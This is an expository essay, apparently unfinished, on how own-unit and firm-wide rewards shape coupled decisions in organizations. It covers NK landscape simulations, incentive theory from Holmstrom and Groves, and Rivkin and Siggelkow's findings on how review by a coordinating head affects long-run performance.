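# Firm-wide and unit-level rewards when units make coupled decisions

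## Coupled decisions and the two ways of rewarding a unit

Organizations divide their decisions among units (departments, divisions, subsidiaries, project teams) because no one manager can make them all. But the units' decisions usually affect one another. A sales division that promises next-day delivery changes what the warehouse should keep in stock, and a warehouse that cuts its stock changes what the sales division can safely promise. Decisions are *coupled* when different units make them and the value of one depends on what the other unit decides.

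Whoever runs such an organization must also decide what each unit's reward depends on. An *own-unit reward*, also called departmental, parochial or local, depends only on the unit's own results. A *firm-wide reward* depends on the results of the whole, and researchers who train artificial agents call it the global or team reward. A reward can also combine the two. If decisions were not coupled, units would pick mostly the same options under either reward, since a unit that improved its own results would also improve those of the whole. With coupling, a unit can raise its own results while lowering everyone else's, and it can refuse a change that would slightly lower its own results but greatly improve the firm's.

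*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes two real cases. When Toyota's stylists proposed a more exciting front panel for the Celica sports car, manufacturing had to rethink its tooling, and its suggestions led to changes in the design. In 1995 the discount broker Charles Schwab set up an electronic brokerage, e.schwab, in a separate building and made it responsible for its own profit and loss. The unit charged a flat price and offered fewer services than its parent, which charged commissions on a sliding scale. It was a success, but customers faced two prices and two levels of service under one brand, and separate computer systems made it hard for staff to see a customer's full record. In 1998 Schwab merged the unit back into the firm, abolished its separate profit and loss account and introduced flat commissions for all trades.

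This case could be evidence against own-unit rewards, since e.schwab's choices caused problems for the rest of the firm. It could also be evidence for them, since the flat price remained after the unit that introduced it was gone, and an undivided Schwab might never have tried it. We can't tell which interpretation is right, because nobody knows how the undivided firm would have fared.

### The NK model

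Researchers get around this difficulty by building artificial firms in which they can look up the value of every possible combination of choices. Much of that work uses the NK model. Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to describe how interacting genes determine the fitness of a species, according to Chen and Tang's *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025). Daniel Levinthal applied it to firms in 1997 in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, and researchers still use it. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), for example, models an industry of 100 firms searching on an NK landscape.

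The recipe is short. A firm faces N yes-or-no decisions: whether to raise the advertising budget, say, or whether to broaden the product line. Each decision makes a *contribution* to performance, usually a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the decision's own setting and on the settings of K other decisions. The computer draws that number at random, once for every combination of those K + 1 settings, so each decision has 2^(K+1) possible contributions. The performance of a full set of choices is the plain average:

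performance = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Eight decisions make 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of choices. The researcher can compute the performance of every set, but the managers in the model cannot. They start with one set, consider a small change, keep it if it raises whatever they care about, and try again. Rivkin and Siggelkow run this search 1,000 times, each for up to 200 periods and with freshly drawn contributions, so that no result depends on a single draw.

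The larger K is, the more the decisions depend on one another. With K = 0, each decision has one better setting whatever the others are, so a firm that corrects its decisions one by one reaches the best set of choices. With larger K, the firm can get stuck at a *local peak*, a set of choices that no single change improves for the firm as a whole, though several changes together might. (The name comes from picturing performance as height on a landscape.) At the maximum, K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every decision, and the performance of a set of choices is unrelated to that of its N neighbours, the sets that differ from it in one decision. The probability that a set outperforms all its neighbours, and so is a local peak, is then 1/(N + 1). There are therefore 2^N/(N + 1) local peaks on average, which is about 28 for eight decisions and about 50,000 for twenty. A firm that changes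 one decision at a time will most likely stop at a middling peak, and its starting point influences which one it reaches.

To model an organization, the researcher divides the decisions among units, and this division is called the *decomposition*. For example, one department might hold decisions 1 to 4 and another 5 to 8. A department's contribution is the average over the decisions it holds. A decomposition is correct when no coupling crosses a boundary between units. Own-unit and firm-wide rewards then lead to the same changes, because a unit's decisions don't affect contributions outside the unit, so any change that raises the unit's average also raises the firm's. The two rewards can conflict only when couplings cross a boundary. *Conformity* (2025) uses the NKCS model, a variant that counts these couplings separately. Each decision depends on K others in its own unit and on C decisions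 in each of S other units, so it has K + C·S couplings in all.

*Bridging Contested Terrain* (Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo, 2002) includes a small table of contributions that lets readers work through such a conflict by hand. It covers six decisions, with decisions 1 to 3 coupled to one another and decisions 4 to 6 coupled to one another. All six start at 0, and performance is .638. Suppose that each decision has its own manager, who is rewarded for that decision alone, and that someone proposes switching decisions 1 and 2 together. Decision 1's contribution would rise from .29 to .55, so its manager accepts, but decision 2's would fall from .73 to .64, so its manager refuses and only decision 1 changes.

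But the promised .55 depended on both switches. By the values in the table, decision 1 now contributes .41. The holder of decision 2 refused to switch in order to protect its .73, but it now contributes .33. Decision 3, whose holder had no say, drops from .64 to .18. Performance falls to .515. Under a firm-wide reward, both managers would have accepted the joint switch, and performance would have risen slightly.

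Where a search ends therefore depends on the reward as well as the landscape. Rivkin and Siggelkow use the term *sticking point* for a set of choices from which a given organization will not move. A firm may stick because its managers know of no alternative they prefer, or because no alternative suits everyone who has to consent. If units change one decision at a time under firm-wide rewards, and eventually try every such change, the sticking points are exactly the local peaks. Under own-unit rewards, the two can differ. The firm may leave a local peak because one unit gains by leaving. It may also stick at a point that is not a local peak, because the one change that would help the firm would hurt the unit that has to make it. Or it may never stick, because each unit's improvement undoes the other's.

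### Three cases with two units

In this example, a firm has two units, A and B, and each makes one decision, which can be set to 0 or 1. In NK model terms, N = 2 and K = 1. The table shows invented contributions for three such firms, with A's contribution before the slash, B's after it, and the firm's performance (the average of the two) in bold.

| Choices (A, B) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
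| (0, 0) | .5 / .7, **.60** | .7 / .7, **.70** | .5 / .5, **.50** |
| (1, 0) | .8 / .2, **.50** | .9 / .2, **.55** | .7 / .7, **.70** |
| (0, 1) | .3 / .8, **.55** | .2 / .9, **.55** | .7 / .7, **.70** |
| (1, 1) | .9 / .6, **.75** | .4 / .4, **.40** | .3 / .3, **.30** |

In Case 1 the firm starts at (0,0) and the units move one at a time. Under firm-wide rewards, neither unit switches, because A's switch would lower firm performance from .60 to .50 and B's would lower it to .55. The firm therefore stays on its local peak permanently. Under own-unit rewards, A switches because this raises its own contribution from .5 to .8. Firm performance drops to .50, and B's contribution falls from .7 to .2. B then switches too, which raises its contribution to .6 and firm performance to .75, the best of the four states. Neither unit has a reason to switch back. If B goes first, the firm passes through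 .55 and ends in the same state.

Nobody planned this outcome, and the units got through the bad state only because their rewards gave them no reason to avoid it. Firm-wide rewards can also succeed with these numbers. A firm that starts at (1,0) moves directly to .75 if B happens to move first, but falls back to .60 if A does. A single manager with authority over both decisions could make both switches at once and skip the bad state.

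Case 2 has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each gain by a choice that leaves both worse off. The firm starts at .70. Under own-unit rewards, A switches to raise its contribution from .7 to .9, which lowers B's to .2. B then switches to raise its own contribution to .4, which lowers A's to .4 as well. Firm performance falls from .70 to .55 to .40 and stays there, because a unit that switched back alone would fall to .2. This sticking point is not a local peak, because one switch back would raise firm performance to .55. Firm-wide rewards keep the firm at .70 and would return it there in two steps if it started at .40.

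The two cases are hard to tell apart from (0,0). In both, A's switch benefits A, B loses exactly .5, and the firm's performance immediately falls. The important difference is at (1,1), which nobody has tried yet. A rule against any change that hurts the firm in the short run is right in Case 2 but leads to a loss of .15 in Case 1.

The *incentive weight*, w, allows for rewards in between. It is how much a unit counts the other units' contributions beside its own, from 0 (own-unit reward) to 1 (firm-wide reward):

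A's reward = A's contribution + w × B's contribution

In Case 1, A gains .3 and B loses .5 when A first switches, so A switches if .3 − .5w is above zero, that is, if the weight w is below .6. In Case 2, A gains only .2 from the same switch, so A makes it if w is below .4. With w = .5, the firm reaches .75 in Case 1 and keeps its .70 in Case 2, and neither pure reward achieves both. This result depends on the numbers chosen, because A gains more from the switch that turns out well than from the one that turns out badly. If A gained .2 in Case 1 and .3 in Case 2, no single weight would work for both.

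In Case 3 the two units' contributions are always equal, so own-unit and firm-wide rewards are equivalent and there is no conflict of interest. From (0,0), either unit can raise the firm from .50 to .70 by switching alone. If the units take turns, one switches and the other stays put, because following would lower the firm to .30. The firm then stays at .70. If both decide at the same moment, each assuming the other will stay put, both switch and the firm falls to .30. Each then calculates that switching back alone would give .70, so both switch back, and the firm alternates between .50 and .30 as long as they keep deciding this way.

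Changing the incentive weight does not fix that. One unit has to go first, or a head who sees both proposals has to pick one. It would also work for each unit to toss a coin before every switch, since exactly one of them would then move half the time, and the firm would settle at .70.

Artificial agents face the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and Dudek, 2026) studies agents that run on language models and cannot communicate. It distinguishes games in which the agents must choose the same action from games in which they must take different roles. In one game, two agents each picked option A and earned 3 and 2. They would have averaged 1.2 each at the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, where each player randomizes and neither can do better by changing its odds alone. The habit of choosing alike helped the agents in that game, but in Case 3 it would keep the firm swinging.

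### The kinds of evidence

With these invented numbers, own-unit rewards do better than firm-wide rewards in one case, worse in another and equally well in the third. Such examples are easy to construct, but it is harder to determine how often real organizations resemble each case and how rewards affect people besides steering their choices.

Economic theory starts from effort, which the three cases leave out. *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) summarizes the standard principal-agent model, in which an employer that cannot observe what an employee does ties pay to an outcome it can observe. Models of this kind can predict how hard a self-interested person would work under a given contract. They can also explain why a firm-wide reward invites free riding, which is working less because others share the reward for one's effort. Most of them assume that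 people are fully rational, so they are of little use for studying managers who do not yet know which combinations of choices work well.

Researchers study that second problem with simulated firms. In most of these models, managers never shirk, but they have to find good choices by trial and error. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) gives the common reason for using simulations that interdependent processes are hard to treat analytically. In a simulation, researchers can follow a search from start to finish and change one thing at a time. Blanco-Fernández, for example, varied how far ahead a chief executive looks in a firm with twelve decisions and three departments, where staff are paid for their department's short-term results. The firm did best when the chief executive looked no further ahead than the staff did, contrary to the usual advice on executive pay. It is doubtful how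 far such findings apply to real firms, because the contributions are random numbers and, in the basic model, managers can read their own unit's contribution without error, which few real managers can do.

Experiments can test whether people behave as the theorists and modellers suppose. Because the researcher assigns the rewards, a difference between groups is an effect of the reward rather than of who chose it, but laboratory tasks tend to be short and the stakes small. Company records cover long periods and real stakes, but firms choose their pay schemes for reasons that may also explain the results. Accounting practice is relevant because the NK model assumes that each unit's contribution can be measured. When one division supplies another, the profit of each depends on the transfer price, which is the price the selling division charges the buying one, and managers can argue over that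 price instead of improving the product.

Designers of artificial agents that learn from rewards can specify the reward exactly and run the same trial thousands of times. Research on these agents distinguishes two properties that the three cases do not separate. Factoredness is whether an action that raises the agent's own reward also raises the performance of the whole, and learnability is how strongly the agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with the actions of others. A firm-wide reward is factored by construction, but in a large group its learnability can be so low that an agent learns almost nothing from it. The newest experiments compare shared and separate rewards for training language-model subagents, which each receive one part of a task from another agent or program.

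## What the economic theory of incentives predicts

Economic models of incentives assume that people are self-interested and calculating. A manager knows how each choice affects pay and how burdensome the effort is, and chooses whatever maximizes pay minus that burden. The manager also expects everyone else to calculate in the same way. The prediction is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Under these assumptions, firm-wide rewards weaken effort, and unit-level rewards let units harm one another.

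### Shared pay and effort

Suppose n people work in a firm. Each chooses a level of effort e, which adds e to output and costs that person e²/2. The cost of a little more effort grows with e and equals the output it adds when e = 1, so that level is best for the group. Each person then produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5 per person.

If the n people share the output equally, each receives

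payoff = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − e²/2

Each person now receives only 1/n of what their extra effort adds, so each stops at e = 1/n. The surplus per person falls to .375 in a firm of two and to .095 in a firm of ten. All ten would gain if everyone worked harder, but anyone who did so alone would bear the whole cost and receive a tenth of the proceeds. This is free riding, and it does not require coupling, since each person's effort here adds the same amount whatever the others do.

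Dividing the output differently does not solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced free riding to the balanced budget, meaning that the members divide among themselves exactly what they produce. Border's (2004) lecture notes on that article, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a full proof that no balanced rule can sustain the best efforts if only total output is visible. In the firm of ten, for example, someone who cuts effort from 1 to .99 saves just under .01 and lowers output by .01. To deter this, the rule must lower that person's pay by at least the saving. Because nobody can see who slacked, it must lower all ten people's pay by that much, or about .1 in total. But output has fallen by only .01, and under a balanced budget total pay can fall only as much as output does.

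The remedy is to let money leave the group. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the best total and nothing otherwise. The firm of ten could pay .8 each for an output of 10. A member who slacks then saves at most .5 and loses .8. Someone outside the group has to keep the remaining 2, or the whole output if the group misses the target. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships. With these numbers, however, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because no one can profitably produce 10 alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that letting money leave the group does not generally secure the best effort levels when the members dislike risk.

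*Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) gives an example with two partners. Working costs a partner 3. Output is either 12 or 0, and the chance of 12 is two-thirds if both work, one-third if one works and zero if neither does. Since each partner's work adds one-third to that chance, a partner will work only if success pays them at least 9 more than failure. The two partners together therefore need a difference of 18, but output differs by only 12. An outside owner can supply the other 6 by adding 2 after a success and taking 4 after a failure, and breaks even on average when both work.

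Maskin then changes the example so that output can be 12, 8 or 0, where 8 never occurs if the first partner slacks and 12 never occurs if the second does. The partners can now reach the best result without an owner if the first takes everything when output is 8 and the second takes everything when it is 12. The impossibility therefore depends on output revealing little about who caused it. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper on Holmstrom's problem, gives a general condition for teams whose output has several dimensions. It implies that with three or more people, each choosing one kind of effort, two dimensions of output are nearly always enough. This matters for a firm that keeps separate accounts for its units, because it observes more than one total.

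Colleagues may also watch one another. Arya, Fellingham and Glover, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, show that weak group pay can be enough when a team repeats its task, because members can punish a colleague who slacks. In one case they construct, a firm that could measure each manager separately does better to tie each one's pay to both managers' results, which gives the managers a reason to monitor each other. Repetition does not solve the problem for Maskin's first pair, though, who see only whether output was 12 or 0. The case for group pay is therefore stronger in a small department than among divisions on different continents.

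The shares also don't have to be equal. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) find that the best incentives are stronger for people whose effort adds more to output and for people whose work complements that of productive colleagues. A firm that follows this rule would spend its limited incentive money where the coupling is strongest.

### Spillovers between units

Own-unit rewards avoid free riding but have the opposite fault. Suppose that a unit chooses how much of some activity x to carry out, such as how many custom orders to accept. The activity brings the unit x − x²/2 and costs the other units kx. Under an own-unit reward the unit ignores the second amount and chooses x = 1, where its own gain is largest. Under a firm-wide reward it maximizes x − x²/2 − kx and chooses x = 1 − k. With an incentive weight w, it counts only part of the harm and chooses

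x = 1 − wk

If k = .4, the firm gets 1 − .5 − .4 = .10 under the own-unit reward and .6 − .18 − .24 = .18 under the firm-wide reward. A weight of one-half leads the unit to choose x = .8, and the firm gets .16. This recovers three-quarters of the loss because the first reductions in x remove the orders that hardly benefit the unit. If k is above .5, the activity does the firm more harm than good under own-unit rewards.

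These numbers seem to favour w = 1, and the weight itself does not weaken effort, because a unit that receives its own contribution plus w times everyone else's still earns the full amount that its effort adds. But with w = 1, a firm with ten units would owe them ten times what it produces. The firm can scale the payments down, which brings free riding back, or charge every unit a large fixed fee, which breaks the budget as Holmstrom's owner does.

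A firm that can do neither cheaply must trade off the two faults. Suppose it has two units and pays each manager a share 1 − s of their own unit's result and a share s of the other's. This is an own-unit reward at s = 0 and a firm-wide reward at s = ½, and for values in between the incentive weight is s/(1 − s). Each manager chooses an effort e, as in the first example, and an activity x, as in the second. Managers keep only 1 − s of what their effort adds, so they choose e = 1 − s. The table shows the surplus per unit, net of the cost of effort, for two strengths of spillover.

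| Harm to the other unit (k) | Own-unit reward | Best mixture | Firm-wide reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | .600 | .615 (s = .19) | .555 |
| .8 | .200 | .409 (s = .44) | .395 |

With the weaker spillover, the firm-wide reward corrects the harm completely but still does worse than the own-unit reward, because it loses more through slack effort than it gains through better choices. The firm-wide reward does better once k exceeds .5. In a real firm, this threshold depends on how strongly managers' efforts respond to pay, which is assumed in this algebra rather than derived from it.

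### Common payoffs and the joint optimum

Even if effort is no problem and every unit wants only what is best for the firm, the units can settle on a poor combination of decisions. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such groups in their theory of teams, where the members share one payoff but have different information. A set of decision rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the common payoff by changing only their own rule. The best set of rules is always person-by-person optimal, but many worse sets may be too.

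In Case 1 from the previous section, (0,0) is person-by-person optimal with a payoff of .60, although (1,1) gives .75. Even if both units know this, neither has a reason to change its decision unless it expects the other to change too. When each unit holds a single decision and everyone knows the payoffs, person-by-person optima are the same as local peaks.

Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal plan is also the best joint plan. As de Waal and van Schuppen (2000) explain in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, this holds if the choices vary continuously and the cost to the team is a smooth, convex function of them. Under these conditions, if no member can improve the team's performance by changing only their own choice, no joint change can improve it either.

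Both parts of the condition matter. Suppose two departments make matching parts at a cost of .25 each, and the firm sells each complete pair for 1. If each department makes 30, one more part from either alone would cost .25 and sell nothing, but one more from both would earn .50. Even if the quantities can vary smoothly, the departments can stop at 30, or at 3, because the payoff has a sharp ridge where the two quantities are equal. Yes-or-no decisions fall outside Radner's condition. To assign computing tasks to processors, De Waal and van Schuppen had to find a substitute for convexity that works with whole numbers. Decisions about whether to open a plant or merge two product lines also fall outside the condition, so a firm-wide reward doesn't guarantee that units will reach the best combination of decisions.

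### Paying each unit for its effect on the others

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead managers to act as a team even though each cares only about their own pay. He studied a conglomerate whose units affect one another only through the head's decisions, such as how to divide scarce capital. Each manager knows things about their unit that the head does not. The managers send reports, the head decides, and each manager then makes their unit's own decisions. A manager whose only pay is their unit's profit may gain by lying, because a false report can bring the unit more capital.

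Groves's solution adds a payment that depends on the rest of the firm:

reward = own profit + profit the head expects elsewhere in the firm, given all the reports − a fixed charge

The first two terms add up to the firm's expected profit, so a manager who maximizes the reward also maximizes that profit. Suppose two divisions, A and B, both want the firm's only spare machine, which would earn 5 in A and 8 in B. If A reports truthfully, B gets the machine and A receives 8 minus the charge. If A claims 9, A gets the machine and receives 5 minus the charge. The lie therefore reduces both A's reward and the firm's profit by 3.

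In Maskin's version of the scheme, a unit's charge can depend on the other units' reports but not on its own. The firm could charge A the 8 that B would earn if A did not exist, and charge B the 5 that A would earn without B. A ends with nothing, and B ends with 3. In effect B has paid 5 for the machine, which is the profit that A had to give up. Each manager does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The difference reward for artificial agents has a similar structure, which is the performance of the whole minus an amount that the agent's own action cannot change. Groves described the payments as prices for the resource, but these prices generally differ from one unit to the next, which most division managers would find hard to accept.

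Ordinary profit sharing also leads to the best decisions in Groves's model, and it requires less information from the head. Groves preferred his own scheme in one respect, because a manager under profit sharing loses money when a colleague decides badly, whereas under his scheme colleagues affect a manager's pay only through their reports. Profit sharing works in Groves's model but fails in Holmstrom's because Groves's managers care only about pay and gain nothing by working less. Even a tiny share of the firm's profit therefore makes them prefer the better decision. Groves acknowledged that a larger share might motivate people more strongly, but he treated that question as outside his method.

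The scheme is less useful for coupled decisions than the machine example suggests. In Groves's conglomerate, no unit's choices directly change another's profit, and managers learn nothing about conditions in other units from what they observe in their own. Maskin reports that Radner and Steven Williams later allowed one unit's private information to affect another's profit, but only by adding or subtracting an amount that does not depend on what the head decides. If something B knows changes how much A would earn with the machine, as will often happen when units are strongly coupled, the scheme no longer guarantees honesty.

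Managers can also collude to cheat the scheme. If A reports that the machine is worth nothing to it, B no longer pays the 5, A loses nothing, and the two can split the saving. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes point out this weakness in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*. They also report that people in the few existing experiments generally did not tell the truth under the scheme, although the researchers could not trace the lies to collusion. People may fail to see that telling the truth is in their interest, a mistake the theory rules out by assuming that they calculate perfectly.

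### Choosing rewards and authority together

Holmstrom models effort in a team whose members have no decisions to coordinate. Groves models a conglomerate whose units must coordinate their decisions, but leaves out effort. Later models combine coordination with either effort or information gathering, and also consider who should have the authority to decide.

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, credit Susan Athey and John Roberts (2001) with first applying the problem of multiple tasks to decentralization. A manager divides time between work for the unit, which is easy to measure, and work with others, which is not. Unit-level pay encourages work for the unit, while company-wide pay encourages cooperation. A firm can also secure cooperation by centralizing decisions, or encourage initiative by delegating them. The result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the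 same hours. Garicano and Rayo use the example of an FBI agent, who can pursue leads in an assigned case or help colleagues look for patterns that point to a terrorist attack. They link the bureau's decentralized structure to its failure before the attacks of September 2001, but they offer their cases as parables and do not claim to have shown the cause.

Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek (2008) left effort out of their model and focused on what managers tell one another. Local managers have information that the firm needs, but nobody can verify their claims, and managers who favour their own divisions will distort them. The firm must therefore choose between centralizing decisions based on distorted reports and delegating them to biased managers. The favouritism is fixed in the model.

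In Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010), managers are biased because of how they are paid. The firm in the model sells two products, each with its own marketing manager, and can put one functional manager in charge of manufacturing both. That manager can standardize production, which saves money but makes each product less suitable for its market. Managers dislike risk, so the cheapest way to make them work hard is to pay them for their own results alone. But a manufacturing manager who is paid only for cutting costs will standardize too much. If standardization saves 7 but loses 8 in sales, the manager still benefits from it even though the firm loses money. Paying the manager partly for sales reduces the bias, but it also adds risk, and the firm must pay the manager more to accept it. The firm therefore also weakens the incentives overall. At the best compromise, the manager is still somewhat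 biased and works less hard than when paid only for cutting costs.

The firm could instead give the product managers a veto. It could then keep strong, narrow incentives, but it would lose every standardization that hurts either product, however large the saving. If standardizing saves 10 but costs one product 1 and the other 6, the firm would gain 3, but the second product's manager would block it. Dessein and colleagues conclude that the veto is better when effort matters a great deal, and that a functional manager with broad, weak incentives is better when it matters less. They also predict that firms should centralize activities whose output is hard to measure, such as research, because strong incentives were never possible there and the firm gives up little. This prediction is more useful than the general trade-off because an outsider could check it.

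Rantakari (2010), in *Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility*, relates pay to how much a firm's surroundings change. His firm has two divisions, and each makes a decision d that should suit its local conditions θ and also match the other division's decision:

profit of division i = benefit of integration − b(dⱼ − dᵢ)² − a(θᵢ − dᵢ)²

In Rantakari's model, the firm decides how strongly its own units are coupled by choosing b, its level of operational integration, whereas in an NK landscape the designer sets the coupling. Shared factories and distribution networks save money, but they raise b and so make mismatches more expensive. Each manager spends personal effort to learn about local conditions and reports to whoever decides, which may be headquarters or the division managers themselves. Each manager's pay depends on both divisions' profits, with the same shares 1 − s and s as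 above.

Managers have the strongest reason to learn about local conditions when their pay depends on their own division's results, because they keep more of the profit that knowledge produces, while firm-wide pay gives them the strongest reason to report it accurately and use it to benefit both divisions. In a volatile setting, local knowledge is valuable, so the firm integrates the divisions more loosely and ties pay mainly to divisional results. In a stable setting, the firm integrates them tightly to save costs. Because it needs less new information and more coordination, it ties pay closely to firm-wide profit.

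In Rantakari's model, however, a firm whose market becomes volatile would perform worse if it delegated more decisions and changed nothing else. Delegation helps such a firm only if it also loosens the links between divisions. Delegation also does not always go with own-division pay. A tightly integrated firm may do best to let division managers decide, provided that their pay depends even more on the whole firm than it would under central control. Rantakari cites the electrical company Brown-Boveri, which tried to rationalize production across countries in the 1970s but continued to judge its German and French managers on their own short-term results. They had little reason to help their Italian colleagues, and the plan failed.

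Dessein and colleagues and Rantakari both favour narrow pay when individual effort or information is valuable, but for different reasons. In Dessein and colleagues' model, broad pay is expensive because managers dislike risk. In Rantakari's model, managers are indifferent to risk, but broad pay weakens their incentives because the two of them must divide a fixed total that no outside party can add to or take from. If headquarters could pay each manager the firm's entire profit less a fixed fee, most of Rantakari's case for own-division pay should disappear. Applying either result to a real firm therefore requires knowing which of the two obstacles that firm faces.

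### Payoffs that everyone already knows

The managers in all these models understand their situation before they act, and none of them tries a combination of choices to see what it is worth. Rantakari's managers have to find out about local conditions, but they know the profit formula and can calculate the right response to whatever they learn. In Dessein and colleagues' model, the savings from standardization are random, but everyone knows the range they are drawn from, and the managers learn how large the savings are before anyone decides.

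Assuming that units know the payoffs from the start removes much of the difficulty in the three two-unit cases. In Case 1, units with own-unit rewards would both switch immediately, since each earns more by switching whatever the other does, and the firm's payoff would never pass through .50. Units with firm-wide rewards would see the .75 in the table and would only have to agree to move together. Managers without the table can't make that agreement, because they don't know that (1,1) is worth moving to. A theory that assumes known payoffs does not predict how often such managers get stuck, or which reward makes getting stuck more likely.

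## Simulated firms: own-unit and firm-wide rewards with and without a coordinating head

Simulated managers start without a payoff table, so a simulation can show how often units get stuck under each reward. Rivkin and Siggelkow's *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003) compares own-unit and firm-wide rewards in simulated firms, with and without someone above the units who reviews their proposals. When managers were capable and decisions were densely coupled, firms without review did better in the long run under own-unit rewards, while firms with review did better under firm-wide rewards.

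### A firm with six decisions

The simulated firm makes six yes-or-no decisions (N = 6), which allow 64 combinations of choices. The manager of one department makes decisions 1 to 3, and the manager of the other makes decisions 4 to 6. At K = 5, each decision's contribution to performance depends on all six choices, so the two departments are as tightly coupled as they can be. The researchers ran the firms on 10,000 landscapes and measured performance as a share of the best possible on each landscape. At K = 5, a firm that chose at random would score about .65 on this scale, because the average combination performs at .5 and the best of the 64 at about .77.

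The firms differ in three ways. The first is the incentive weight, which the model calls INCENT. The second is the managers' ability, which is how many alternatives to the current settings a manager can weigh in one period. A department's three yes-or-no decisions have eight combinations, so a manager who can weigh seven alternatives overlooks nothing within the department. The third is the role of the head of the firm, who either approves everything or reviews the proposals and chooses what is best for the firm.

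In each period, both managers start from the firm's current choices. Each ranks their own department's alternatives by the reward they would bring if the other department changed nothing, and reports the top-ranked ones to the head. A head who approves everything puts both managers' first choices into effect, so both departments may change at once. A head who reviews the proposals compares the possible combinations and picks the one with the highest firm performance, which may be no change.

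The invented numbers below show one such period. All six decisions start at 0, and the table shows the results of changing one department's decisions while the other's stay the same. The alternatives not shown are worse for both departments.

| Change | A's contribution | B's contribution | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .50 | .60 | .55 |
| A switches to 110 | .80 | .40 | .60 |
| A switches to 010 | .60 | .44 | .52 |
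| A switches to 011 | .46 | .84 | .65 |
| B switches to 101 | .40 | .80 | .60 |
| B switches to 001 | .56 | .68 | .62 |

Suppose also that if both departments change at once, the firm's performance falls to .45, whichever changes they make. Neither manager can foresee this, because each assumes the other will change nothing.

Under own-unit rewards, A's manager prefers 110 and B's manager prefers 101. If the head approves everything, both changes go ahead and the firm drops from .55 to .45. Under firm-wide rewards, A's manager prefers 011, which would bring the firm to .65, and B's manager prefers 001, which would bring it to .62. Both changes go ahead, and the firm again drops to .45.

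When the head reviews proposals, as in Rivkin and Siggelkow's 2006 article, each manager sends up two, and the head considers every combination of these with the current settings, nine in all. Under own-unit rewards, A's manager sends 110 and 010, B's sends 101 and 001, and the head picks 001 alone, which yields .62. Under firm-wide rewards, A's manager also sends 011, and the head picks that, which yields .65. A's manager doesn't propose 011 under own-unit rewards because it would lower A's contribution from .50 to .46.

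### Long-run performance

The table shows the long-run results of the 2003 model at K = 5, with managers who weigh all seven alternatives. The two approximate levels are calculated from differences given in the article's text.

| Reward | Head approves everything | Head reviews | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-unit | .810 | .896 | .086 |
| Firm-wide | about .72 | about .93 | .211 |

Without review, firms with own-unit rewards score about .09 higher than firms with firm-wide rewards, but with review, firms with firm-wide rewards score .03 to .04 higher. The worst of the four firms has firm-wide rewards and no review. It scores only .07 more than a firm that decides at random, even though its managers want only what is best for the firm and know every option in their own departments. The best firm differs only in that someone checks the managers' proposals against each other.

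Review is therefore worth about two and a half times as much under firm-wide rewards as under own-unit rewards. *Balancing Search and Stability* thus qualifies the common view that a head who protects the firm's interest has little to do when managers already pursue it, and the related view that capable subordinates need less oversight.

The result applies when decisions are densely coupled. With no coupling (K = 0), able managers find the best set of choices under either reward, so a reviewing head has nothing to correct.

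### Why a common goal is not enough

Firm-wide rewards give the managers the same goal, but each manager still has to guess what the other will do, and in this model both guess wrong whenever both move. This is the difficulty of Case 3 in a larger firm. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) describe "mutually destructive improvement efforts" by managers who each improve their own part of the landscape and worsen the other's. Under firm-wide rewards, managers can do the same damage even when they are trying to help the whole firm.

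Suppose a manufacturer has two workable plans: sell standard goods cheaply or sell custom goods at a high price. It currently makes custom goods and sells them cheaply. The marketing manager sees the custom production and raises the price to match. In the same period, the production manager sees the low price and switches to standard goods, so the firm now sells standard goods at a high price. Next period both managers correct the mismatch in the same way, and the firm returns to where it began. Each manager made the best available response to what the other was doing, and both would be happy with either plan.

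The rules of the model make such loops common. Each manager's next choice depends only on the other's current one, so an unreviewed firm is running two separate searches whose steps alternate. Under firm-wide rewards, each search leads to a sticking point, because every step in it would raise the firm's performance if the other manager's choices stayed the same. But the firm settles only if both searches lead to the same sticking point. At K = 5, a set of choices is a sticking point for these managers if it outperforms the seven alternatives in each department, which has probability 1/15. A landscape therefore has 64/15, or about 4.3, sticking points on average. Two searches will often end at different ones, and the firm then keeps combining one department's choices from one sticking point with the other department's choices from another. These mismatched sets perform slightly worse than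 a random set, since each manager can see a better option.

Own-unit rewards don't prevent loops. Of the unreviewed firms with own-unit rewards, 60.8% were still changing after period 80. These firms were in loops. Managers who weigh all seven alternatives always respond to the same situation in the same way, and there are only 64 situations, so a firm that is still changing after 64 periods must have returned to an earlier set of choices and will repeat the same sequence forever. Probability theory gives almost the same share, about 61%, for two managers whose best responses are unrelated, as they are at K = 5.

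Own-unit firms score .810, compared with only about .72 for firm-wide ones, partly because the own-unit firms that settle do very well. They stop only where each department holds the best of its eight options given what the other is doing, and at K = 5 such a set of choices averages about .95 of the possible maximum. For the overall average to be .810, the own-unit firms that keep moving must average about .72. Their loops are also less damaging than those under firm-wide rewards, because at many points in an own-unit loop one department's settings happen to suit the other's current ones, while in a firm-wide loop neither department's do.

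### Review changes which moves are possible

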